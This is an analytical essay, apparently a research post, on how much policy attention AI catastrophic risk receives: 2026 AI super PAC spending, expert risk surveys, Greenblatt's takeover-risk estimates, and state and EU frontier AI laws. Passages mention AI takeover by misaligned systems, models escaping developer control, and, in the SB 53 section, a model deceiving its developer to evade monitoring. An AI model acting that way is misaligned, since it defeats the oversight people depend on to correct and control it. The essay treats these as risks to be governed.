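The 2026 congressional elections show the two sides more clearly, because each organized its own super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't give any to candidates' campaigns. Leading the Future, the largest network on the industry side, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman was another of its largest donors.

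Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, set up Public First to back candidates of both parties who want stronger safeguards. *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* (Urwin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had announced a first donation of $20 million to the group by February 2026. The industry side had far more money at that point.

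By the election, the safety side had outspent the industry side. Gage, using Transformer's campaign finance tracker, reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by November 6, before the post-election reports were due. The industry side spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that want stronger rules spent $44.4 million, or 61%. By share, advocates of regulation went from a small minority of Commission meetings in 2023 to a majority of American election spending in 2026.

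Other counts differ. The writer Molly White's tracker, which Stan cites, shows AI super PACs spending $79 million across 68 seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives more than $180 million, but that figure counts donations, including any money not yet spent. The donations came from AI companies, executives and investors on both sides, and went to super PACs and to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors.

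Reported spending on candidates probably understates the industry side's resources. In mid-October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million, already slightly above Gage's later figure for its whole side. Stan reports that it finished with just over $20 million in the bank, which leaves about half of the original $100 million unexplained. Some of that may never have arrived, since Hashim and Irwin also report that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI staff. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

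Only part of the $44.4 million should count as attention to catastrophic risk. Gage separates safety groups such as Public First, which worry about catastrophe from advanced AI, from populist ones, which object mainly to who controls AI. Two populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, had announced or spent about $5 million by mid-October, so most of the total probably came from the safety groups. But even Public First presented itself partly as a response to fears about jobs, mental health and privacy. The industry side is mixed too, since Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

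The largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

This was a doubtful victory for the industry, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", though as the losing candidate he had an obvious reason to see it that way. His account resembles what Sorokin and Matros call empowerment, in which the leading side's effort makes the other side's effort more productive.

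In November, the groups that wanted stronger rules did much better. The table follows Gage's account of the general election.

| Group | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed candidates who favor light regulation | Lost all three competitive races it entered, and won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Backed supporters of AI safety rules in both parties | Its Democrats won, and its Republicans mostly lost |
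| Tomorrow Together | Opposed six candidates | All six lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed five candidates | All five lost |

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, similarly describes industry PACs "falling flat" while safety PACs "won big". Hashim counts South Carolina's Senate race as the only competitive one that Leading the Future entered, while Gage counts three. The network spent $3.2 million supporting the losing Republican there according to federal records, or $4.8 million according to press reports.

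We can learn little from these results about what the money achieved. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the candidates the populist groups opposed were Republicans. Public First's record, in which Democrats won and Republicans mostly lost, is what we would expect if its money had no effect. Gage warns that the money's effect is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave, and Hashim thinks that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, point out that more people cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

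### Whether money decides outcomes

The cryptocurrency industry, whose super PACs were the model for Leading the Future, has a longer record of election spending. Its main network, Fairshake, advertised 86 wins in 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that this rate came from spreading money across races that its candidates were sure to win. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. In Ohio, the industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won.

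*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted 12 competitive races with a result by the morning after the election. The side backed by the two industries lost nine of them. The industries had spent $74.7 million on losers and $28.3 million on winners. Crypto accounted for $170.5 million of the industries' $250 million total, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026).

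Research on lobbying supports the same conclusion. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak relation between a side's resources and its success. Defending existing policy was a bigger advantage than having more resources. They argue that existing policy already reflects the power of the groups that shaped it, so there is little reason to expect the richer side to keep winning policy changes.

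A weak relation between money and outcomes doesn't show that an extra dollar is useless. Donors spend most where they expect a close fight, so large sums tend to go to candidates and causes in trouble. If the crypto industry's $64 million moved Ohio by two points and Brown still won, the money would look wasted in a table of wins and losses. To measure the marginal return, we would need similar races in which spending differed for reasons unrelated to how close they were, and the 2026 results don't provide them.

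Advertising in general elections may have low returns, however. The CeSIA post cites research showing that brief contact from a campaign has almost no effect on how people vote, and a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The record of crypto's super PACs fits this. They backed winners with $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent in competitive primaries, but Fairshake lost three of the four competitive general-election races it entered. Primary voters can't rely on party labels, so advertising may persuade more of them.

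For catastrophic risk, the advantage of existing policy matters more than the balance of spending. Advocates of federal safety rules mostly want Congress to pass something new, while their opponents only have to stop it. Even with 61% of the election money, the advocates could still be the weaker side in Congress. If they get a law passed, they gain the advantage, because repealing it would require a new majority.

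Money can also influence policy without changing who wins. White argues that much of the crypto super PACs' power in Congress came from legislators' fear of them, and Hashim expects members to be less afraid of the AI industry's groups after November. If they are right, the safety groups' $44.4 million may have been useful without changing any result, because it showed legislators that someone would defend them. The CeSIA post is less optimistic about super PACs because they try to reach the public and rarely speak to the 100 to 1,000 officials and advisers who make most of the decisions. At $150,000 each, $44.4 million would pay nearly 300 people to speak to those decision-makers for a year, almost four times as many people as the advocacy organizations in McAleese's table employ.

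## Expert judgements of how much attention catastrophic risk warrants

To judge whether 5% of a field's staff or money is too little for catastrophic risk, we need to know how much it should get. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, offers one rule. As Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an organization should rank risks by likelihood and impact, then divide its effort in proportion to the harm it expects from each. Applying the rule to AI requires estimates of harm, which Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to provide. Hung and colleagues compared the same panel's ratings of economic sectors with federal documents.

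### The MIT Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, they read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can change their own. This study, led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, had three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

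The study sorts AI risks into 24 categories, and experts rated only those they said they knew about. For each category, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and again assuming that both take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

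| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 3.44 or less | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

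Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 categories had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The order of the top few is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (17% to 26%) and competitive dynamics (12% to 22%) overlap.

These percentages are high partly because the definition of catastrophe is broad. A wave of cybercrime that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would qualify. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths and produced estimates for 2030 of between 0.01% and 0.35%. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. On the other hand, the scale stops at 5, so a disaster that kills a million people scores the same as human extinction. Anyone who thinks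 extinction is thousands of times worse can't get the right share from these scores.

Comparisons between categories have another weakness, because different people rated different risks. Of the 272 experts, 125 claimed expertise in AI pursuing its own goals and only 34 in environmental harm. If people specialize in the risks that worry them most, each category was rated by people who were especially worried about it. All the experts also chose the three risks from the whole list that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%, and dangerous capabilities got 21.6%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity.

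### From ratings to a deserved share

The table below shows several ways to turn the panel's answers into the share of attention that dangerous capabilities deserve. Dangerous capabilities account for 4.7% of all mentions of risk in the federal documents.

| Rule for dividing attention among the 24 risks | Share for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|
| Equally | 4.2% |
| In proportion to mean severity | about 5% |
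| In proportion to votes for the top three concerns | about 7% |
| In proportion to the chance of catastrophe | at most 8% |

The second row assumes that the average risk scores about 3, since Saeri and colleagues say typical scores cluster around "substantial", the third of the five levels. The last row is an upper limit, because dangerous capabilities account for 21.5 percentage points out of a total of at least 257. The six risks in the earlier table contribute about 107 of those points, the other 12 above the 10% line contribute at least 120, and the remaining six contribute at least 30.

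Federal documents mention dangerous capabilities about as often as they should under the first two rules, but perhaps little more than half as often as they should under the last. We can't tell from the expert ratings which rule to use.

The boundaries between categories also affect how much attention a risk seems to warrant. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Merging the two categories would give the combined risk a smaller claim on attention than the separate categories had in total, although the danger would be the same.

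Hung and colleagues warn that expert ratings and document shares are different kinds of quantity, and this applies even more to the severity of risks than to the vulnerability of sectors. On their rescaled range from 0 to 1, dangerous capabilities would score 0.62, false information 0.61 and a typical risk about 0.5. Document shares vary much more, from under 6% to 49%. Subtracting the shares from the ratings would therefore produce "gaps" that mostly ranked the risks in reverse order of document count.

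People can also use the study to argue that catastrophic risk gets too much attention. An article in TechTarget contrasts the breadth of the experts' concerns with policymakers' focus on security. It argues that governments often respond quickly to concerns about cybersecurity, misuse and national security, but they treat fairness, effects on workers and the concentration of power as less urgent.

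### Why severity doesn't settle the share

Dividing effort in proportion to harm makes sense if returns are logarithmic and all risks are equally solvable, because a risk that is twice as severe should then have twice as many people working on it. But if total value grew with the square root of the number of people, that risk should have four times as many.

A less severe risk can deserve priority for funding if it is cheaper to reduce. Suppose one risk has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and $10 million would lower that chance by 0.1 percentage points, while another has a 10% chance and the same sum would lower it by 1 point. The next $10 million should go to the second risk. Some measures against severe risks may need few people. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives the example of screening synthetic DNA orders, a relatively cheap and long-advocated measure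 that the American AI Action Plan mentions but that is still not mandatory. A handful of people who got it passed might do more about biological weapons than a large research program.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts which measures would work or what they would cost. Their second scenario does not clearly answer these questions, although it shows the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities falling by about 10 points. They suggest that the worst risks may have fallen more because they are easier to reduce, because work on them is already under way, or because they started higher. The experts may also have imagined different policies, since the scenario's description was deliberately short.

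Even taken at face value, the falls don't give a clear order of priority. With the measures, the chance of competitive dynamics causing a catastrophe falls by about 10 points, to 7%, while the chance for environmental harm is still 12%. We could give competitive dynamics more attention because the measures work, or environmental harm more because so much of the risk remains.

Existing law also complicates the comparison. Fraud, murder and discrimination are often illegal whether or not the culprit used AI. A severe risk that a well-staffed agency already handles may need fewer additional people than a milder risk that nobody is responsible for.

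A fixed limit on acceptable risk does not depend on shares of attention. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of the national security specialists surveyed put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and William (2026) acknowledge in *AI and the Future of National Security* that the survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

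A limit of this kind fits the absolute measure better than the share measure. The right amount of work is the amount needed to bring the danger below the limit, and ten thousand new jobs in privacy law wouldn't change that amount unless they also reduced the danger. Someone would still have to work out how many people are needed, because neither survey included that question.

### What AI safety leaders want more of

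*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) comes closer to measuring the value of one more person's work, because it included direct questions about resources. The respondents were attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). In February, 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100 was 25%.

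Respondents rated whether the community working on existential risk should, "on the current margin", do more or less work on each kind of danger, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). People using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI, the danger closest to loss of control, scored −0.14.

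In another question, respondents could choose up to three types of work that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14.

The head of CeSIA cites these answers in support of more advocacy. They suggest that these leaders think one more person in governance would do more good than one more in technical research, but they don't show that catastrophic risk deserves a larger share of AI policy. The questions were about how one community should divide its own resources, so respondents didn't have to say whether a civil servant should move from deepfakes to loss of control.

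The phrase "on the current margin" could also be read in two ways. A commenter guesses that some respondents thought in absolute amounts, imagined the whole field growing and marked everything up, while others thought in shares of a fixed total. Someone in the second group who wanted more work on human power grabs had to mark something else down, even if they would have been glad to see both grow. The −0.14 is therefore weak evidence that too many people work on misaligned AI. It also came almost entirely from respondents who expect artificial general intelligence after 2032, while those who expect it sooner leaned toward more work on misaligned AI.

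A severe risk can be less neglected if existing institutions are likely to handle it. One respondent wanted the community to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, and more on authoritarian takeover because those same agencies might cause it.

The choice of guests probably affected the results. The same commenter says the summit favored one school of thought, which represents perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. The commenter adds that widely read memos had urged attendees to prioritize human takeover. An organizer accepts that some people read the memos before answering, but thinks many did not, and that the memos became prominent partly because attendees voted for them. Another commenter names five schools that think differently, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers.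 An attendee replies that about half of these were decently represented.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives the largest numbers in this debate. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the chance of an AI takeover at different levels of political effort. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for careful safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety. Plan D has only a small, poorly supported team inside a company, and Plan E has almost no dedicated effort.

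Greenblatt put the risk at about 45% under Plan D, which the CeSIA post describes as roughly today's world, and 7% under Plan A. According to the same post, Greenblatt has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19%. The new figure goes with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would now remove 26 percentage points of risk, down from 38.

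Both figures are the value of a complete change in how the world treats AI. To estimate the value of one more advocate, we would have to multiply them by the chance that this person moves the world from Plan D to Plan A. If an advocate raised the chance of Plan A by one in 100,000, the expected benefit would be 0.00026 percentage points with the new estimate and 0.00038 with the old one. The revision cuts this benefit by about a third, but the benefit depends much more on the advocate's chance of causing the change, which Greenblatt's figures don't include.

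In 2025, Greenblatt advised working mainly on Plans C and D, where company staff and leaders matter most, even though Plan A had by far the lowest risk. Even an excellent plan can be a poor use of the next person's time if it is unlikely to happen. The head of CeSIA objects that this framework treats political will as fixed, when advocates could increase it. They disagree about how much a given amount of advocacy changes the odds of Plan A.

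Greenblatt put the risk under Plan E, which involves almost no effort, at 75%. Moving from E to Plan D therefore removes 30 points, more than the revised estimate for moving from D to A. The CeSIA post describes Plan D as perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. If they caused most of the difference, returns would diminish very steeply, and a newcomer would do the most good at a company with nobody in that role. But a company with no such staff is probably careless in other ways too, so the 30 points can't all be credited to the ten people.

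### Resilience as the neglected defense

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan instead call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by keeping a hospital running when attackers have shut down its computers.

If they are right, the next person might do more good by strengthening hospitals, power grids or disease surveillance than by campaigning for an international agreement. The argument is stronger for misuse than for loss of control, because a hospital can recover from a cyberattack, but people may not get a second chance against AI systems they can no longer stop. The two camps overlap somewhat, since memos by attendees at the Summit on Existential Security proposed crisis plans and infrastructure for resilience.

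Neither the share measure nor the absolute measure, as applied to AI governance so far, can test this judgement. Many of the people who make society more resilient are network engineers and public health staff who would not describe their work as AI policy. A fair count would include the part of their work that protects against AI-enabled disasters, and it might show that far more people already work on resilience than on AI governance.

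## Whether attention without legal force should count

A government can mention a danger in many documents without requiring anyone to act on it. Most of the UN submissions, speeches and bills in the earlier counts have no legal force. Excluding them could make catastrophic risk look either more neglected or less neglected, depending on how often documents about it are legally binding compared with documents about other AI issues.

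### Scoring 21 laws, declarations and company policies

Franklin's 2026 exercise graded the attention that 21 instruments gave to 29 risks by how much force was behind it. The instruments include the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration (a 2023 statement by governments about the risks of advanced AI) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's own safety rules). An instrument got 1 for acknowledging a risk without doing anything about it, 2 for specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body backed those provisions. The average score was 0.64 out of 3.

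Franklin also grouped the 29 risks into eight broad categories. At that level, 58% of the cells were empty, 30% held only a mention, 10% held real provisions and 2% held provisions with enforcement. The 21 instruments and eight categories make 168 cells, so 2% is only three or four.

| Category of risk | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 |
| Governance and institutions | 0.85 |
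| Security and conflict | 0.73 |
| Long-term and existential | 0.67 |
| Information | 0.62 |
| Operations and infrastructure | 0.48 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 |
| Economic | 0.30 |

Catastrophic risk falls mainly under alignment and control, security and conflict, and the long-term category. All three score above the overall average, and together they have 48% of the points in the table, compared with 37.5% if all eight categories scored the same. By the share measure, catastrophic risk gets more than an equal share of attention, and economic risk is the neglected one. The absolute scores are much less reassuring, since even alignment and control averages barely more than a mention.

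Company policies account for much of that lead. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies each score 2.3 on both alignment and security, whereas the EU AI Act scores 1.3 on alignment and 0.5 on security. But Franklin gave no company policy a 3 on any risk. Almost all the 3s went to the EU AI Act and the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, for provisions such as penalties for prohibited uses of AI. If only the 3s counted, catastrophic risk would probably lose most of its lead.

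Franklin did all the scoring alone, but others can check it against the published excerpts and reasoning. The choice of instruments matters more, because Franklin picked them partly for their relevance to frontier AI (the most advanced models), and documents about frontier AI naturally discuss losing control of it. A sample with more laws on hiring software and copyright would have given economic risks a higher score. The average also gives a company's promise the same weight as a law that binds every provider in the European market, and it counts the step from no mention to a mention as equal to the step from a provision to an enforced provision.

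Franklin concludes that new governance work would have the highest marginal return in the emptiest categories, such as economic risk. This would follow if all the categories were equally important and tractable. But Franklin also observes that governments and companies cover the risks for which they already have tools, such as safety tests, while addressing job losses would require labor ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together. If that explains the uneven coverage, economic risk scores low partly because it is hard to govern, and one more person might achieve less there.

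### Many bills, few laws

American states introduce far more AI bills than they pass. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 bills and 144 new laws in 2025, up from 634 and 99 in 2024. Only two of the 144 laws (1.4%), in California and New York, deal with catastrophic risk from frontier models.

Counting only laws with legal force hardly changes this figure. MultiState found that 27 of the laws contained no mandates, such as those that only set up a study group. Without them, the two frontier laws are 1.7% of the remaining 117. Another 67 laws concern deepfakes, and many of these ban or criminalize the conduct they describe, so they bind people at least as firmly as a law on frontier models does.

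The share rises much more if we count only the 28 of the 144 laws that put specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. The two frontier laws are 7% of those. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) applies a narrower filter and finds 210 bills that could affect private AI development or use. Twenty had passed when it was published, and the two frontier laws are 10% of those. So the same two laws make up between 1.4% and 10% of a year's lawmaking, depending on which laws we count.

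The number of bills then rose while the number of new laws fell. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, but Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. Illinois added a frontier law a few days later, one of about 110 new AI laws by then. Connecticut had enacted only one part of the California and New York model, protection for whistleblowers at frontier companies.

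By Babwah Brennen's count, states enacted 159 AI laws in all of 2025, so frontier laws fell from 1.3% of the year's total to about 0.9% by early July. The number of new frontier laws also fell, from two to one. But a law stays on the books after the year it passes, so the number of frontier laws that companies have to prepare for rose from two to three. An absolute measure should use that running total to judge how much protection exists, and the yearly number to judge how active legislators are.

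Frontier bills may also be unusually likely to pass. Future of Privacy Forum names five states that considered one in 2025, and two of them passed it, while only about 12% of all AI bills became law. This comparison is rough, because it compares a share of states with a share of bills and rests on five cases. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) lists frontier bills in six states, but only Illinois had passed one by July 2026. Legislators were much more active on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Babwah Brennen counts more than 100 bills and 14 laws on them in the first half of the year.

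### What the three state laws require

The three states use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of California's statute, defines it as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. These thresholds are far lower than the MIT study's thresholds of a million deaths or $100 billion.

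A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who develops one has to publish basic information when releasing it, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers, whose revenue, including affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year, must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. This document explains how they test for dangerous abilities, what they do about the results, and how they stop thieves from copying an unreleased model. They also have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

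The incidents that developers must report include one very close to loss of control. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even if nobody was hurt, when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds registration with a new state office, which large developers pay for. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly audit by an independent firm with no financial interest in the developer.

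| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

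Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties. In Illinois, a large developer that operates without registering can also owe $1,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

All three laws have legal force, but they let companies decide much of what they must do. A developer must describe how it handles dangerous abilities and breaks the law if it doesn't do what it described, so a developer that promises less has fewer legal obligations. The laws don't specify how safe a model has to be, and none lets officials withdraw a model because they consider it dangerous.

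Amendments weakened both bills. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that, after the New York legislature had passed the act, an amendment reduced its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. A count of laws would be the same with either set of penalties.

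Three laws also give less than three times the protection of one, because most large developers operate in all three states and a framework written for California will largely satisfy New York. The later laws matter mostly where they go further, as with Illinois's audits, or as backups if another is preempted or struck down. Federal law could preempt SB 53, and Babwah Brennen describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

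### The European rules

The EU AI Act puts much stronger powers behind similar duties. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce its "systemic risks", the EU's term for large-scale harms from such models. A voluntary Code of Practice describes in detail how to do this, and covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Most of the relevant companies have signed it, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them.

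These duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them until August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A strict filter would not have counted the rules during that year, even though companies were already signing the Code and discussing their safety practices with the Commission's AI Office. Companies knew when the fines would become possible, and a penalty can change behavior before it takes effect if its start date is known.

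Since August, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But the Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions and use these powers if those fail. How much it can use them also depends on having enough qualified staff.

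Other parts of the Act have less force now than planned. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software used to screen job applicants, will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into a regulated product. The delay raised the frontier rules' share of enforceable European AI law, though it added nothing to those rules.

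### Choosing the weights

We could give attention without legal force less weight instead of excluding it. Suppose a legislature considers 100 AI bills in one year and 200 in the next. In the first year, 10 of the bills concern catastrophic risk and none passes, while 10 of the other 90 become enforceable laws. In the second year, 8 bills concern catastrophic risk and 2 of them pass, along with 12 of the other 192. In the table, each failed bill counts for one point, and the number of points for a law varies.

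| Points for an enforceable law | Points for catastrophic risk | Its share of all points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a plain count of bills) | 10 → 8 | 10% → 4% |
| 3 | 10 → 12 | 8.3% → 5.3% |
| 10 | 10 → 26 | 5.3% → 8.0% |
| Failed bills get no points | 0 laws → 2 laws | 0% → 14% |

If a law and a failed bill count equally, catastrophic risk became more neglected by both the share measure and the absolute measure. If a law counts as ten failed bills, the risk became less neglected by both. The absolute amount of attention rises if a law counts as more than two failed bills, but the share rises only if it counts as more than six, so the measures disagree if a law counts as three.

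AI Policy Tracker's *State-level consumer AI legislation* (2026) gives a state three points for each enacted law and one for each pending bill, and subtracts one for each veto. Nothing in the data shows whether an enacted law should get three points or ten. If a pending bill matters only because it might pass, three to one is the right ratio when a third of pending bills become law. MultiState's figures for 2025 put the proportion at about one in eight, which suggests a ratio of eight to one. But most states have two-year sessions, as MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* notes, so some of the 2025 bills could still pass in 2026. If frontier bills pass more often than others, they should also get more points while they are pending.

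Weighting laws by the size of their penalties gives odd results, even though it seems more objective, because the relative weights change with a company's revenue. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine is $300 million, 300 times the largest fine for one violation in California. For a company with $500 million, it is only about 15 times as large. The right weight would also depend on how likely the regulator is to discover a violation and act on it. A $1 million fine that a company has a 50% chance of paying is a stronger deterrent than a $100 million fine it has a 0.1% chance of paying.

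A deeper problem with using any of these weights to measure neglectedness is that a count of laws, like a count of mentions, measures what people have achieved rather than how many are trying. If 500 specialists had worked for years without getting a single binding law, a count weighted by legal force would show total neglect, when it might be more accurate to say that 500 people were trying and failing. The weighted count indicates how much of the problem remains, which belongs under scale or solvability in the 80,000 Hours formula.

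A new law can even make the next person to work on a problem more valuable. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required independent audits, but the State Assembly delayed them until 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Illinois will require them from 2028. Because of the Illinois law, someone who develops a good way to audit a safety framework now has a buyer with a deadline.

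### Voluntary frameworks that became law

The best argument for counting non-binding attention is that the binding rules grew out of it. Leading AI companies were already publishing safety frameworks before any American state required them. California's legislature acknowledged this in the findings at the start of SB 53, which call the frameworks an industry best practice, and then argued that some developers' reporting is too inconsistent to protect the public. New York's legislature used almost the same words, and both states' laws made the existing practice mandatory.

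SB 53 also made the frameworks partly enforceable. As of 2026, California can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework, though Franklin is right that a company's policy has no enforcement of its own. Someone who persuaded a company to make a specific commitment in 2024 may therefore have helped create an enforceable rule without knowing it. The company can still weaken the commitment, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

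Failed bills and advisory documents also helped shape later legislation. Future of Privacy Forum describes SB 53 as a narrower successor to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. AI Policy Tracker's formula would subtract a point for that veto, even though the bill gave legislators something to build on. SB 53 also cites the nonbinding recommendations of an expert working group. The audit requirement that California dropped reappeared in Illinois a year later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish and implement safety frameworks.

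This history shows that non-binding work can lead to law, but it doesn't show how often. We notice the voluntary frameworks because legislators copied them, and we rarely hear about the declarations that nobody used. Legislators might also have written stricter rules if the companies had not supplied a model that suited their own interests. And even if the first few frameworks were very valuable, Franklin may be right that more of them would now add little, since legislatures already have plenty of examples to copy.

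### Symbols and reassurance

The political scientist Murray Edelman made the classic argument on the other side in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He studied American regulation, including antitrust law, and argued that it often gives different things to different groups. Small, well-organized groups such as companies get tangible benefits, because they know what they want and watch what officials do. The wider public, which is worried but unorganized, gets a symbolic law or speech that suggests someone is dealing with the threat. People then feel reassured and stop pressing for action, whether or not much has changed.

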